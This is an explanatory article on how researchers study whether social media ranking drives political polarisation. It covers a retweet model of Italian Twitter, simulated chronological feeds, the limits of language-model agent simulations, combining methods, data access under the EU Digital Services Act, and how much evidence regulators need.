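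The researchers applied this model to political debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, with 7,000 to 10,000 regularly active users and 75 to 90 politicians and news outlets. In 54 of 55 months, the model described users' retweets better than the assumption that each month would repeat the last. The exception was March 2020, when Covid-19 caused widespread disruption.

The model's monthly values for collective measures also correlated with the real values, at 0.86 for the number of retweets and 0.61 for segregation, which here means how far the politicians and outlets fall into groups with separate audiences.

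These tests are easier to pass than they look. Pisani and colleagues fitted each month's parameters to that month's retweets and calculated the real collective measures from the same retweets, so the model describes each month in hindsight rather than forecasting it. The model they compared it with was easy to outperform because it had no adjustable parameters. A harder test would be to fit the model before a platform changes its ranking and then predict what happens.

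Pisani and colleagues used the model to simulate a chronological feed, in which users saw only accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user a month, and segregation fell in every simulation. When only a random 10% of users had the feed, segregation still fell in 86% of simulations. Warning users about manipulation techniques had almost no effect on segregation. A chronological feed might therefore make audiences less segregated even if it does not change people's feelings about the other party, which experiments on individuals measured.

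The main weakness is that the researchers had no record of what anyone saw. Two users may retweet the same politicians because a recommendation system showed them both the same posts, or because both chose to follow those politicians. The model assumes that recommendations cause the similarity. If much of it comes from users' own choices, the simulation overstates how much a chronological feed would change. The model also keeps the politicians' and outlets' posts fixed, and its users can't start retweeting new accounts, so it leaves out incentives to post differently and the growth of users' networks.

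### The problem with language-model agents

Researchers don't write the rules of behaviour in simulations with language-model agents, so errors are harder to find. Pisani and colleagues describe checking these simulated societies against real collective behaviour as a "central open challenge". They cite evidence that language models predict the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters but overestimate effect sizes.

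Such errors can grow when agents influence one another. In the invented example, a spillover of 0.6 multiplies the direct effect by 2.5. If the agents overreact to one another by a third, the spillover rises to 0.8 and the multiplier doubles to 5.

Reproducing familiar patterns is also weaker evidence for simulations that use language models than for other simulations. A language model's training data include many articles about echo chambers, so agents that form echo chambers may be reproducing what those articles describe. A fairer test would use a platform change that happened after the training data's cutoff date. Researchers would publish the simulation's prediction before comparing it with users' individual reactions and the collective outcome.

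### Combining methods

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want research on social media to follow the example of climate science and public health, where experiments on the whole system are rarely possible. In those fields, researchers use observation to spot a trend, experiments to test individual steps, and models to connect the two. If methods with different assumptions give the same result, one false assumption is less likely to explain it. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a weakness, such as relying on the same few months of American data. The methods also have to measure the same thing, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues call for standard measures of outcomes such as affective polarisation.

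They also suggest using convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology. If recommendations influence a user's preferences, the record of those preferences should contain traces of past recommendations. Ecologists have used this idea to study predators and prey, which influence each other much as users and algorithms may. Its use on social media is still only a proposal. An election that changed preferences and recommendations together could also leave similar traces.

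Whatever the combination of methods, it should test a prediction that rival explanations do not share. The table gives one for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Distinctive prediction | Decisive data |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking favours hostile posts | Exposure to them changes as soon as the ranking does, even though users follow the same accounts | Every post the system considered and showed, before and after the change |
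| Feedback between user and algorithm changes tastes | Reactions to randomly chosen posts shift after personalisation begins | Reactions to random posts from new users with randomly chosen start dates |
| Ranking changes what people post | Authors change their posts on the affected platform but not elsewhere | The same authors' posts and views on two platforms around a ranking change |
| Hostility spreads between contacts | The effect on each person grows with the share of their contacts treated | Surveys in communities randomly assigned different levels of coverage |
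| Friend suggestions segregate networks | People who receive random suggestions build more mixed networks | Suggestions shown and accepted, with some chosen at random |
| Long-distance contact sorts people, even without ranking | Party and other loyalties align after people go online, even with chronological feeds | Surveys before and after staggered launches of a platform without ranking |
| Effects outlast their cause | Places that had the feature and lost it stay more polarised than places that never had it | Years of surveys in regions where the feature came and went at random |

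### What researchers can obtain

Most of these data belong to the platforms. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as posts and their engagement figures. Researchers can also request internal data, but a national regulator must first vet them and approve the request. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to civic discourse and elections, or measures to reduce those risks.

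The European Commission's detailed rules for the second route took effect in October 2025. Under these rules, researchers may request data such as records of what individual users saw and reacted to, networks of relationships, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of platforms' own product tests. Records of what users saw would allow Pisani and colleagues to check the part of their model that they now have to infer. Past clustered tests could show how strongly users influence one another, at least for the outcomes that companies measure.

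Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not let them make a platform run an experiment, and a company that has never surveyed its users about political hostility has no such data to share. Platforms can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would threaten security or trade secrets. Pisani and colleagues add that platforms have restricted their research interfaces and that enforcement of the access rules has been slow.

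Open platforms let researchers change the feed themselves. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that Bluesky and similar networks allow experiments on live systems without a company's permission. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a Bluesky feed of posts about academic papers that attracted more than 1,000 users a day, none of whom were paid. A political feed could run for years in the same way. But its users would have chosen it and would probably keep other feeds too, so it would be better for testing how people react to a ranking than for estimating the ranking's effect on a country.

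### Acting before the evidence is settled

Bak-Coleman and colleagues question whether regulators always need causal evidence, since some rules have a legal or moral basis of their own. To justify action against illegal content, for example, researchers may only need to show that platforms fail to stop its distribution. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also see little reason why companies, which already choose their rankings to suit business priorities, should not take widely shared social goals into account. They point out that waiting carries risks, as does acting on incomplete evidence.

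This argument is convincing for rules that do not depend on a claim about polarisation. For example, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. If the purpose of this requirement is to give users a choice, it succeeds when they have one, regardless of any effect on their political views.

A rule meant to reduce polarisation needs more support, because changes to platforms can have unwelcome side effects. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. Meta's reduction of political content left extremist pages in Italy with a larger share of what remained, and Brazil's ban on X seems to have left the platform more one-sided.

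Regulators should need stronger evidence for a measure when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to reverse. Requiring platforms to share data with researchers is fairly cheap, and a government can withdraw the requirement. Imposing one ranking on hundreds of millions of people is riskier, especially if its effects would outlast the rule.

Regulators could also produce evidence by randomly choosing which regions adopt a new rule first. If the rule has to apply everywhere within two years, the remaining regions would serve as a control group until they adopted it. Randomising by country would make the estimates too imprecise. With the EU's 27 members, 1,000 survey respondents in each and a correlation of 0.02 between respondents in the same country, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.16 standard deviations. With the EU's roughly 240 statistical regions, and the same sample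 size and correlation within each, it would be about 0.05.
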